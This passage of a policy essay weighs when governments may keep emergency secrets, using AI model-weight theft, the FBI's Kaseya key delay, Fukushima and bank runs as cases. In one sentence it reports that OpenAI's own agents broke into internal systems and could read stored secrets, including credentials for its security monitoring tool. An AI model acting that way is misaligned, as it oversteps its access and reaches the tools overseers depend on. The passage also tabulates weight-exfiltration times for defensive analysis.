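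She argues that writing the exceptions into law doesn't help, and borrows a thought experiment from the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet. Lawmakers list every emergency they think would justify suspending the law, but then one arises that isn't on the list. The government can claim that this emergency is so pressing that it must suspend the list too.

Mokrosinska gives some examples of governments lowering the threshold for exceptional measures. British ministers used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings from March 2003 about going to war in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, replied that the most important Cabinet discussions would always seem exceptional, so their minutes might never be released in less than 30 years. The French government took emergency powers after the attack on the Bataclan theater in 2015.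 Two weeks later, it used them to search the homes of climate activists and put some of them under house arrest during a United Nations summit.

These cases show that officials stretch exceptions, but not that no exception can hold. Officials stretch ordinary laws too, and most people don't conclude that those laws have no authority. But the argument against exceptions is stronger for secrecy than for most emergency powers. The French activists knew they were under house arrest and could complain. If an agency quietly extended 30 days of secrecy to 60, the people it kept the secret from wouldn't know to complain.

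Mokrosinska does not conclude that officials must always disclose. She uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. Justifying an act means giving reasons for it that hold independently and in advance. Vindicating it means finding afterwards that, all things considered, nobody has reason to regret it, even though it was wrong. Suppose the agency breaks the 30-day rule by staying silent until day 45, and it catches the thief and recovers every copy. People might be glad that it did. On her view, the agency still had no authority to break the rule, and the next agency cannot cite the case as a precedent.

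She leaves open how a country should express vindication. Some scholars would have prosecutors decline to bring charges, or have the head of state issue a pardon. Others would let the public judge the officials, and perhaps excuse them. Each of these requires somebody to disclose what happened, because the public can't forgive or condemn the officials if it never learns about the extra 15 days.

Vindication also depends on luck, because an equally careful agency might stay silent until day 45 and still lose the thief. And it gives officials little guidance on day 30, when they have to decide. Mokrosinska considers the objection that officials need a rule for recognizing exceptional cases. Following the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, she answers that a case covered by a rule would not be exceptional. That may be logically right, but it does not help officials decide.

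She does think secrets can be legitimate on other grounds. A government decision can bind people because someone with legitimate power made it, whatever its content, and in that case they need not know the content. So the legislature's 30-day rule could have authority, as long as the government respects basic rights and the rule of law and someone can oversee what it does. Poland's secret cooperation with CIA prisons on its territory fails this standard both because it was a deep secret and because it covered up human rights abuses.

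### The argument from self-preservation

Gabriel Schoenfeld, a scholar of national security, would give the government much more freedom to keep secrets. In *Necessary Secrets*, he calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" (quoted in Friedman and Hansen, 2012, *Secrecy, Transparency, and National Security*). He thinks survival can outweigh a loss of openness, because a democracy that an enemy has destroyed cannot hold anyone to account, and he uses this argument to defend the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

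He also appeals to something like consent, arguing that citizens choose to stay uninformed about such matters because whatever they know, their adversaries will know too. Pozen accepts a version of this argument. He counts it as a victory for democracy when a people openly decides which kinds of secret to allow, lets officials keep them, and reviews the results later. But he doesn't think the argument works for deep secrets. An official who believes the public would have agreed to one cannot test that belief without making the secret shallower. He also thinks a people that lets a small group pursue policies nobody else can discover or stop has given up governing itself.

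The law professors Friedman and Hansen question whether survival is at stake as often as Schoenfeld supposes. Schoenfeld criticized the New York Times for revealing in 2005 that the Bush administration was monitoring communications without warrants. They reply that the emergency created by the September 11 attacks had long passed by then, and that nothing threatened the nation's existence. They add that the framers of the US Constitution may have accepted hiding some things from the people, but did not accept hiding the basis of policy from Congress.

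The self-preservation argument is hard to answer when a country might not survive. Most AI emergencies will be less serious than that. A stolen model might let a rival state catch up by a year, which would be bad but would not end democracy. Governments have also broadened what they count as security. Mokrosinska mentions a 1989 British law that gave the Security Service the job of protecting the nation's "economic well-being." When the danger is real, a government has reason to hide information from the enemy, but not necessarily from a judge.

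### Four conditions

Most of these writers could accept four conditions for keeping a secret in an emergency, though Schoenfeld would resist some of them.

1. Disclosure would really cause the harm. Officials should be able to explain who would learn what, and what they would then do.
2. The government hides as little as it can, from as few people as it can.
3. The secrecy has an end date, or another release trigger, meaning an event fixed in advance that ends it.
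4. Someone other than the keeper of the secret judges whether to keep it.

Chinen's work on intelligence shows why the link between disclosure and harm needs checking case by case. Secrecy achieves little if the adversary already knows the method. Some methods also survive exposure better than others. An enemy who learns that its code has been broken can change it overnight, but a large army eventually has to move where satellites can see it. Chinen would heavily discount a claim that secrecy is needed when officials cannot answer hard questions about it. American courts have sometimes been just as demanding. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to act on the government's conjecture about the harm.

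In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann suggests that a government can often conceal the content of a secret and still make public its reasons for secrecy. He also thinks every decision to keep a secret should be accountable to at least one other "pair of eyes" with no ties to the authority that made it. The end date addresses Chinen's fear of endless delay, and it has to come early enough to be useful. He notes that governments often declassify documents decades too late for anyone to use them to hold an official to account.

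The writers would still disagree about the judge. Schoenfeld wants courts to defer to the executive on national security secrets, which would leave the judge with little to do. If Sagar is right, even a determined judge may see only what the executive chooses to show. They would also disagree about deep secrets. Schoenfeld thinks survival can justify one, Pozen can hardly see how a liberal democracy could justify one, and Mokrosinska thinks a deep secret never has democratic authority, although people may later be glad someone kept it.

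Schoenfeld, Thompson and Mokrosinska also disagree about what officials may do when no published rule covers the emergency, as might happen if an AI system made a kind of discovery no legislature had thought about. Schoenfeld would say that officials who hid it to save the country had done their job. Thompson would want at least a few trusted representatives to review the decision in private. Mokrosinska would say that the emergency itself gave the officials no authority, and that if they hid the discovery without any other authority, they should expect to answer for it afterwards.

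## Does the risk of alerting a thief justify secrecy?

Officials can easily explain what a thief might do with a warning, and that risk is a strong reason for secrecy while the weights are still leaving the data center. It becomes a weak reason once the thief has a complete copy, because nobody can be certain of getting a digital copy back.

### While the thief is still copying

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills about 2 terabytes. An intruder copying it out at 100 megabytes a second would need about 5.6 hours. An intruder trying to blend in with ordinary traffic might send only 1 megabyte a second, which would take about 23 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress the weights first. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the thief shrinks the file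 to a tenth of its size.

| Speed | Whole file (2 terabytes) | Second half only | Compressed file (0.2 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 12 days | 2.3 days |

A leak during this time could prompt the intruder to speed up, switch to a route that nobody has found, or delete the logs. A thief who has copied most of a model has a strong reason to hurry, because a copy with missing layers generally won't work.

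The defenders' obvious remedy is to cut the connection, but that alerts the thief about as much as a public announcement would. So they need secrecy only until they are ready to cut it. Getting ready takes some time, because if they close one route and miss another, the intruder will know they are looking and use the one they missed. Chris Inglis, then the National Cyber Director, described a similar problem with ransomware to a U.S. House of Representatives committee in November 2021. He said that if the government acts in the first instant, the criminals may escape and keep their access to victims they haven't attacked yet, but "if you wait too long, then there are too many victims."

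Waiting also lets a thief copy more of the weights. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief gets another 18% of the file every hour. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief gets less than 0.2% in an hour and less than 9% in two days. An agency could spend a weekend preparing if the transfer is slow, but even an afternoon is too long if it is fast. The agency might be able to quietly slow the connection so that the transfer takes days instead of hours, although a thief who is watching the transfer could notice.

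The copying can therefore justify complete silence toward the public, but only for as long as the copying would take, which is hours or days. If a rule let the government hide a theft for 30 days, the secrecy could outlast even the slowest transfer in the table, so the government would need another reason to use the full 30 days, such as trying to trace the thief.

Keeping the theft out of the news is also not enough if the thief can read the company's messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents broke into some of the company's internal systems that July and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Before any official spoke publicly, a thief with that kind of access might learn what the defenders had noticed. An agency could tip off the thief by emailing the company's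 security team.

### While investigators trace the thief

When the connection goes dead, the thief will suspect that someone has noticed. He still won't know whether investigators have identified him or found the computer that received the file, and they now need to keep that secret. Inglis told the committee that ransomware gangs rent servers they can tear down and quickly rebuild once someone exposes them. Someone who steals model weights could do the same. In the first hours, the only copies may be on one or two rented machines, and police who reach those machines in time might seize every copy.

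A thief who is an insider may also flee. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a hidden recorder, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He had a one-way ticket out of the United States, according to a court filing (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). A judge kept him in custody after prosecutors pointed to his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia," as quoted in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. His trial is due to start on January 20.

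The case concerns conversations in an executive meeting room, not model weights, and no court has found the engineer guilty. But it shows why officials might need to keep an investigation quiet for a while. If they had announced their suspicions before the arrest, he might have used the ticket. The arrest removed that risk, and the Justice Department then published the charge.

Tracing the thief is a weaker reason for silence when he works for a foreign government. He is probably already in his own country, beyond the reach of American courts, and his employer may have moved the file to its own computers within hours. Investigators may still want to find out how he got in, but they can do that while warning other AI companies in confidence, so that he can't use the same method against them.

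### After the copy has left

Seizing a server that holds stolen weights is different from recovering a stolen painting, because the thief may have another copy and can't prove that he doesn't. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that Chinese companies could also distill a stolen American model into smaller and cheaper ones. Deleting every copy of the original file would not remove those models.

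Once a thief has copied a model, a warning gives him little he can use, though he might hide his copies better or start using the model sooner. Silence, meanwhile, leaves his possible targets unprepared. If the stolen model is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, a hospital that doesn't know about the theft might put off its security updates until next month.

Officials may still have good reason to hide particular facts, such as a suspect's name, an informant, or a server they are watching, but they can usually do that and still announce the theft. The hard case is when the thief doesn't know that anyone has noticed, and the police are two days from raiding what they believe is the only machine with a copy. Two days of complete silence might well be worth it, but two months would be much harder to defend, because the longer the thief has the copy, the less likely it is to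 be the only one. An agency that asks for more time should have to explain why it thinks it still knows where all the copies are.

### No public case of stolen weights so far

No theft of a leading AI company's model weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that none happened, because a government could have kept a theft secret.

Two incidents in 2026 came fairly close. In one, described in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos and used it, but did not copy its weights. In the other, the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

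OpenAI kept an older breach from the public for much longer. A hacker got into an internal staff forum in early 2023, and the company told its staff and board that April, but the story came out only in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI's reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties, neither of which concerns catching the hacker.

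### The Kaseya key

No theft of AI model weights has been made public, so the best evidence on alerting a thief comes from a ransomware attack. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then sell the victim the key. On July 2, 2021, a Russia-based gang called REvil spread ransomware through a product made by Kaseya, a Florida company whose software lets IT firms manage their clients' computers. The attack hit 54 of Kaseya's customers directly. Most were IT firms, and through them it reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses around the world, including schools and hospitals.

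The FBI secretly got into the gang's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files. It did not give the key to Kaseya until July 21, according to a Washington Post report summarized in CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*. The Post wrote that the FBI held the key for almost three weeks. The handover came only 19 days after the attack, so the FBI must have had the key within the first few days.

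The FBI was planning an operation to disrupt REvil and did not want to alert the gang. *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2021), drawing on the same report, notes that other agencies agreed to the delay. But in mid-July REvil's platform went offline without American intervention, and the hackers disappeared before the FBI could act.

Victims spent those weeks rebuilding their systems. One IT firm, JustTech, had to restore all of its clients' systems, and its security teams worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month. Its owner, Joshua Justice, told the Post that clients had cried and asked him whether their businesses would survive.

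Nobody has published a good estimate of what the delay cost. Analysts told the Post that an earlier release could have saved victims millions of dollars. Techdirt's *FBI Sat On Ransomware Decryption Key For Weeks As Victims Lost Millions* puts the cost in the hundreds of millions, but that figure may cover the whole attack. The key was less useful to the many victims who had restored their files from backups, and Kaseya's spokeswoman was not sure how many of the 54 ever used it. A government assessment found that the attack had done less damage than officials first feared.

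Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's Cyber Division, defended the decision at the House hearing. He compared it to choosing a slow treatment that cures a relative's disease over a quick one that doesn't. He said several agencies had agreed that it was best to "play the long game." He also said that criminals had written the decryption tool, so the FBI had to test it repeatedly to make sure it would not open new back doors into American systems.

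The FBI's delay was a reasonable gamble. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the committee, cited reports linking one alleged REvil member to more than 3,000 attacks. An operation that shut down the gang for good might have spared far more victims than the delay harmed, and the FBI couldn't have known that REvil was about to vanish. But the victims bore the losses from the delay. When Representative James Comer asked whether the bureau had estimated those losses, Vorndran said he was not prepared to answer. Earlier in the hearing, he had urged Congress to make companies report attacks faster, saying that the help the FBI can offer within 24 hours may decide whether a business survives.

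The need for testing explains less of the delay. The security firm Emsisoft extracted the key from what the FBI had given Kaseya, put it into its own decryption tool, and tested that tool, all within ten minutes. Fabian Wosar, its chief technology officer, said the job would have taken about four hours if his team had not already known REvil's software. This method also avoids running a program that criminals wrote.

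The FBI's timing is the hardest part to defend, because REvil disappeared in mid-July and Kaseya didn't get the key until July 21. For about a week, there was no active gang to tip off. The FBI may have expected the hackers to return, as they did in September. But if it had decided in advance to release the key as soon as the gang went offline, or after a set number of days, victims might have had it several days sooner.

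An early release might not even have alerted REvil. In September the gang wrote on a Russian-language forum that one of its coders had accidentally sent out the universal key by clicking the wrong thing. The gang had reasons to lie, but if it believed this, it still didn't know, seven weeks after the handover, that the FBI had been in its servers.

The authorities had more success after they handed over the key. A grand jury secretly indicted Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian accused of carrying out the Kaseya attack, in August, and Polish authorities arrested him in October. MeriTalk reported that several governments worked together that same month to knock REvil offline after its return. The silence in July may have protected a source that helped later, but investigators did all this while the victims had the key.

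The public learned about the delay from the Washington Post in September. Maloney, a Democrat, and Comer, a Republican, then wrote to the FBI to ask for a briefing on its legal and policy reasons. *Comer Seeks Answers on FBI's Handling of Widespread Ransomware Attack* (Office of Rep. James Comer, 2021) reproduces part of their letter. The two lawmakers still had not received a briefing by the hearing seven weeks later. The planned operation had fallen through long before then, and the story had been in the newspapers for weeks, so fear of tipping off the gang could hardly explain why the FBI had not briefed them.

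### How the law lets officials surprise a suspect

The officials who defended the Kaseya decision described an agreement among agencies and did not mention a judge, although American law has stricter requirements for keeping some less important secrets.

Officers who search a property normally have to tell the owner. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 3103a, lets a judge approve a delayed-notice warrant, which allows officers to search first and tell the owner later. The judge must have reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could lead to harm, such as a suspect fleeing, evidence being destroyed or someone being seriously injured. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*, the warrant must also forbid officers from taking physical property, and usually phone or email communications.

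The officers must then give notice within 30 days of the search, or by a later fixed date if the facts justify one. A court can extend the delay, but only on an "updated showing" that officers still need it, and by no more than 90 days at a time unless the facts justify longer (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020). The 2001 version required only that notice come within a "reasonable period." In 2006, Congress replaced that phrase with the present limits (Counsel Stack, *Additional grounds for issuing warrant*) and ruled out delays meant only to keep a trial on schedule. Without a fixed period, officials could put off notice forever, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) warned about government demands for electronic records.

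At the same time, Congress required judges to report to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts within 30 days after a delayed-notice warrant ends or a judge refuses one. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3103a* explains that each report must include the offense, the decision, the length of the delay and any extensions. The office sends Congress a yearly summary, and its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* page lists one for every year from 2007 to 2024. These summaries let legislators see how often judges allow delays without revealing searches that are still secret.

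Much of this would suit a theft of model weights: a judge who knows from the start, a deadline, a new justification for each extension, and published totals. But the statute allows officers to hide a search from the person whose property they searched, and does not address hiding a crime from people the criminal may harm next. A government could use such a warrant to search a suspect's server secretly, but it could not cite the 30-day delay as a precedent for not warning a hospital.

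A sealed indictment keeps a criminal charge secret until the authorities can make an arrest. Vasinskyi's August indictment was still sealed when police caught him on October 8 as he crossed from Ukraine into Poland, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A suspect who knew about the charge would probably have stayed at home. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment in November. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced another unsealed indictment, charging three people with conspiring to divert servers with American AI technology to China.

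An indictment sealed until the suspect's arrest could stay secret for years if the suspect never travels, but officials don't always wait that long. On the day they unsealed Vasinskyi's indictment, they also announced charges against a Russian, Yevgeniy Polyanin, although they believed he was still abroad, according to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*. By then they had seized $6.1 million that they traced to ransom payments.

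Sanctions need secrecy for an even shorter time, only while officials prepare the order. When the US government freezes a foreign hacker's assets, it gives no warning, because the hacker could move the money within seconds. It then publishes the hacker's name immediately, because banks can't block an account until they know whose it is.

A government that wanted cloud companies to search their servers for stolen weights would also have to tell them how to recognize the file, and with so many companies involved, the thief would probably hear about the search. The government could prepare the request in secret and then send it to all the companies at once. But a cloud company that deletes a copy of the weights can't tell whether the thief has others, whereas a bank that freezes an account knows how much money it has stopped.

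## Does the risk of panic justify secrecy?

Officials use the word "panic" to mean either a stampede, in which people flee blindly and trample each other, or a run, in which depositors or investors hurry to take their money out before everyone else does. Crowds rarely stampede and usually need the information, so fear of a stampede is a poor reason for secrecy. But fear of a run can be a good reason to withhold the affected institution's name for a while, if somebody can use the time to stop the run.

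### Crowds in disasters

Sociologists have looked for panicking crowds for decades and have found very few. Clarke (2002), in *panic*, quotes Enrico Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, as saying that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

One of Clarke's examples is a fire at a Kentucky supper club in 1977 that killed 165 people. Roughly 1,200 people were in the main room when staff told them to leave, and most lined up calmly at the exits. Some screamed, pushed and jumped over tables once the smoke and flames reached them, but they did not attack each other or shove weaker people aside. Clarke thinks more of them would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

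Reports of panic can also be wrong. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictional news program about a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the program, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. This tells us little about how people react to a warning they do believe. Hurricane Katrina is better evidence because the danger was real. Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues concluded that many stories of mayhem after the storm were myths, according to Scientific American. Much of the "looting" was people taking food for their families and neighbors when shops could not process payments and no rescuers had come.

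*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that people usually panic only when they think they are about to be trapped, the ways out seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. News that someone has stolen a model would not normally create these conditions. An AI-run attack on a city's power and hospitals might come closer, but people would then need to know where to get help.

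None of this research covers an AI emergency, and Clarke admits that there are no complete statistics on how often crowds panic. Still, an official who wants to withhold information because the public might panic should have to explain why people would behave differently in this case than the people studied did.

Officials may be the ones who panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) discuss leaders who fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive." People who fear a panic can also withhold information from those who need it to run the response. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives left even government officials unaware of how bad things were because they hoped to keep people calm.

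### The Fukushima forecasts

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Almost immediately, a government computer system called SPEEDI began forecasting where the wind would carry the radioactivity. The public saw none of its forecasts for almost two weeks, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis*.

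Officials in the nearby town of Namie had to guess where the radioactivity was spreading. On March 12 they led residents to Tsushima, a district in the northwest of the town, because they believed the winter wind was blowing south, but it was carrying the radioactivity toward Tsushima. *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (Onishi and Fackler, 2011) reports that the evacuees stayed there for three nights. Children played outside, and some parents prepared rice with water from a mountain stream.

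*The Prometheus Trap / Men in Protective Clothing-2* reports that the prefecture received SPEEDI's results by e-mail on the night of March 12 and did not use them. The prefecture told the evacuees this on May 20, and Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, asked, "Isn't this murder?"

According to an internal science ministry memorandum, the minister and other senior officials decided on March 15 to withhold the forecasts, which could "by no means be released to the public." The forecasts reportedly included one that assumed all the radioactive material in the reactors would escape. Kan Suzuki, then the vice minister, denied that anyone had made that assumption but said publishing such an estimate could have caused panic. A ministry official said the memorandum was inaccurate and senior officials had not decided to withhold the forecasts (The Japan Times' *ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012)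 reports both denials).

The dates suggest that fear of panic was only part of the problem. The evacuees left Tsushima on March 15, the day of the alleged decision, so it cannot explain their three nights there. Japan's political leaders did not know about SPEEDI at first, and the prefecture failed to pass on the data it had. Fear of panic better explains why officials stayed silent afterward.

The officials had a more respectable reason to hesitate. The forecasts were uncertain because nobody knew exactly how much radioactive material was escaping, or when. But Namie's officials still had to decide which way to evacuate, and they did so by guessing about the wind. Iwasaki (2013) writes that SPEEDI predicted the wind's direction fairly well, and that the people of Namie would not have fled the same way as the fallout if they had seen the forecast. The ministry could have published the direction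 at once and withheld the worst-case estimate until someone had checked it.

In an AI emergency, officials could divide their information in a similar way. Suppose a stolen model is phoning people in their relatives' voices and asking for money. People need to know that they should hang up and call back, but officials could withhold an untested estimate of how many bank accounts the thief might empty.

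### Why depositors run

Many people expected old software to fail when the year 2000 began, and Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, worried that the public would rush to withdraw money from banks. Disaster research gives little reason to dismiss that worry, because Quarantelli excludes financial panics as a separate subject.

A bank lends out or invests most of what its depositors give it, so it can't repay them all at once. If they all try to withdraw their money, those who come last may not get it. Butkiewicz notes that before the United States had federal deposit insurance, depositors lost some or all of their money when their bank failed. A depositor who joined a run in 1932 might therefore have been thinking clearly. Accurate information, even when calmly presented, can start such a run if it shows that a bank is weak.

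Gorton and Ordoñez (2020), in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*, argue that a central bank can stop runs by lending to banks without naming them. Unlike most theories of bank runs, theirs assumes that each depositor worries only about whether the bank's assets are good, not about what other depositors will do. They describe the depositor's demand as "show me the money!" rather than "give me the money!" in an earlier version, *Fighting Crises* (2016), which sets out the mathematics.

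### A model with ten banks

Suppose there are ten banks, each with one large depositor. Each bank wants to invest $100 million of its deposit in a project that has a 20% chance of failing. If the project fails, the bank has to repay the depositor out of an older asset, such as a bundle of mortgages.

The older asset is worthless at one of the ten banks. Nobody knows which bank it is, but each bank knows its own odds. Five shaky banks each have a 16% chance of being the one, and five solid banks each have a 4% chance. Depositors can't tell a shaky bank from a solid one, so they put the chance at 10% for every bank. A depositor can pay $600,000 to have the bank's asset inspected and withdraw the money if the asset is worthless.

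A depositor who doesn't inspect loses the $100 million only if the asset is worthless and the project also fails. The chance of that is 10% times 20%, or 2%, so an inspection saves the depositor $2 million on average. That is more than it costs, and all ten depositors inspect. In symbols, a depositor inspects when

(1 − p)(1 − q)K > γ,

where p is the chance that the asset is good, q the chance that the project succeeds, K the amount invested and γ the cost of inspecting.

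In the model, this rush to inspect is the run. The weak bank loses its deposit and can't invest. The others keep theirs but must compensate their depositors for the cost of inspecting. A bank could avoid an inspection by investing only $30 million, which would cut the expected saving to $600,000, but then $70 million of worthwhile investment would not happen.

Before the crisis, depositors might have put the chance of a bad asset at 2%. An inspection would have saved them $400,000 on average, too little for anyone to bother. The crisis began when bad news, such as a fall in house prices, raised their estimate to 10%.

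Now the central bank offers to exchange government bonds for the banks' assets. The bonds are worth slightly less than the average shaky bank's asset. The shaky banks accept, because bad news about their assets might leak if they stay out. The solid banks refuse, because they would give up too much.

| What depositors know | Chance that a bank still has the bad asset | Average saving from an inspection | Do depositors inspect? |
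|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange has taken place | 10% at every bank | $2 million | Yes, at all ten |
| Five unnamed banks have exchanged their assets | 2% at every bank | $400,000 | No |
| Which five banks have exchanged their assets | 0% at those five, 4% at the others | $800,000 at the others | Yes, at the five solid banks |

If the names stay secret, a depositor's bank has a 50% chance of holding bonds. It has only a 2% chance of holding the bad asset, because there is a 50% chance that it kept its old asset and a 4% chance that the old asset is worthless. So the depositors leave their money in the bank, even though there is still a one-in-five chance that one of the solid banks holds the bad asset.

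If the central bank publishes the names of the five banks that borrowed, their depositors can relax, since government bonds now back their deposits. But depositors at the other five, which are the sounder banks, learn that their banks have no bonds. They now have reason to pay for an inspection, and the disclosure sets off a run on those banks.

Gorton and Ordoñez think stigma would stop a shaky bank from announcing that it holds bonds, even if it were tempted to. The announcement would reveal that the bank's old asset was probably worse than average, and depositors would remember that after the crisis.

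Only the names are secret in this model. The depositors have to know that the central bank made the offer and roughly how many banks accepted it. Otherwise they would still see a 10% chance of a bad asset, and all of them would inspect. So the model supports a shallow secret but not a deep one.

The model includes the cost to taxpayers, who have to pay for the bonds if the assets turn out to be worthless, but it leaves out other dangers of secrecy. Banks may take bigger risks if they expect a secret rescue, and politicians may misuse public money if they think nobody will find out. Ordoñez acknowledged both dangers in the American Economic Association's *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020), and said the task was to curb those incentives without harmful transparency.

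### The clerk who named the borrowers

The best evidence on what happens when the names of banks borrowing from the government become public is from the Great Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government lender, began making confidential loans to banks in February 1932. The public knew about the program but not which banks were borrowing.

In July, Congress passed a law requiring monthly reports of new borrowers. President Hoover planned to veto it, but the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would not be published without congressional approval. On August 22, while Congress was away, the clerk of the House, South Trimble, published a list anyway, and newspapers spread it widely. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) recounts these events.

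Trimble's only report to publish covered loans approved from July 21 to July 31, so a bank approved on July 20 stayed off the list. Trimble had not chosen the weakest borrowers, so a researcher could compare listed and unlisted banks fairly. Anbil's *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (2018) found that depositors withdrew more money from the banks on the lists. An early draft of that study estimated a 5–7% loss in the ratio of deposits to assets, according to Vossmeyer's *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (2016).

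Trimble published four more lists, the last in January 1933. Anbil and Vossmeyer studied southeastern banks that could borrow either from the RFC or from the Federal Reserve's confidential lending program, the discount window. They compared 55 named banks with banks that had used only the discount window. The two groups looked similar at the end of 1931, but the named banks' loans later fell by 15.3 percentage points more as a share of assets, and their bonds and securities by 9.8 points more.

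The lists also seem to have scared off banks that had not yet asked for help. Vossmeyer counted applications from five states and found that the RFC received an average of 3.45 a day from new applicants before the first list was published and 0.60 a day afterwards. Using a statistical model that allows for the previous day's applications, Vossmeyer estimates that publication raised the chance of a day with no new applications by 23 percentage points. But part of the drop may have happened because many of the banks that wanted loans had already applied, and the model can't rule that out.

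Other research is more favorable to disclosure. Vossmeyer mentions a 2001 study by Mason that found positive effects from publication. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) examines 1933, when the government closed the country's banks and some reopened later than others. The banks that reopened late carried a stigma for a decade and lost money to their rivals, but the towns they served recovered from the Depression as quickly as other towns. Disclosure can therefore badly hurt a weak bank while doing little harm to the local economy.

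### Hiding the name but not the rescue

In its first months, the RFC followed the approach that Gorton and Ordoñez recommend based on their model. The public could know that the government was rescuing banks and on what terms, but not which banks were borrowing. The Bank of England went further in 2008 and made emergency loans covertly. In a later review for the bank, quoted by Gorton and Ordoñez, Ian Plenderleith judged that covert lending had been right because markets were so fragile. A covert loan gives a bank cash to pay the depositors who leave, but it can't reassure the others because they don't know about it.

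Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the same crisis, gave a narrower defense. He said in 2009 that publishing borrowers' names "in real-time, in the midst of the financial crisis," would have made the lending less effective. That is a reason to delay publication until the crisis is over. Anbil's study goes further and suggests that never naming borrowers would reduce stigma. But the first names in 1932 came out three to five weeks after the RFC had approved the loans, while the banking crisis was still going on. Depositors might have cared much less about a loan their bank had repaid two years earlier.

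Governments also have ways other than secrecy to stop depositors from singling out weak banks. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), the earlier version of Anbil's paper, found that the stigma faded for the first banks on the lists after Trimble had named others. In 2008, Treasury officials pressed the largest American banks to accept government capital together, so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. According to Vossmeyer, Timothy Geithner, who helped run the rescue, told the bankers that the program would become stigmatized if they didn't all accept. A government could do something similar in an AI emergency by ordering every AI company to replace its passwords and inspect its servers in the same week. The order would be public, but it would not reveal which company had lost its weights.

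### When no lender can stop the run

Some AI emergencies could start an ordinary bank run. If customers heard that a model was breaking into accounts at one unnamed bank, they might withdraw their money from several. A central bank could lend to those banks while engineers fixed the vulnerability, and it would have the same reasons not to name them as in any other bank run. Deposit insurance would also help if it covered the thefts, because insured customers would have little reason to rush to withdraw.

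Bitcoin fell by up to 14% after the warnings of December 2026. It has no central bank to lend its holders money, and a loan would not fix the cryptography that protects their coins. Developers can't easily upgrade the network in secret either, so secrecy mostly delays the fall in price. Meanwhile, people keep buying coins without knowing about the weakness, possibly from sellers who do know.

Secrecy without a rescue can even make a run worse. Before the central bank makes its offer, the ten depositors know that one bank is weak but not which one, so they suspect all ten banks. The December warning about encryption left people in much the same position because it did not say which kinds were weak.

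Hiding a name also works badly when there are few candidates. Customers learn little about their own bank when a government announces that one of thousands has borrowed from it. But if the government announces that a leading AI company has lost a model, investors have only a handful of companies to suspect. Reporters named the companies behind the encryption findings within a day.

Sometimes the bad news is already public and people haven't paid attention to it. After several American banks failed in March 2023, Liberty Street Economics (2025), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that their weaknesses were already apparent in their 2022 reports. Keeping a rescue secret would not have hidden those reports. An official who wants to keep a secret to prevent a run should therefore check how much of it investors could work out for themselves.

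Before agreeing to secrecy, an overseer should ask who will use the delay, and to do what. A plan for the central bank to lend to the bank that night is a good answer, but saying that markets might fall is a weak one, because they will probably fall anyway when the news comes out.

### Trading on the secret

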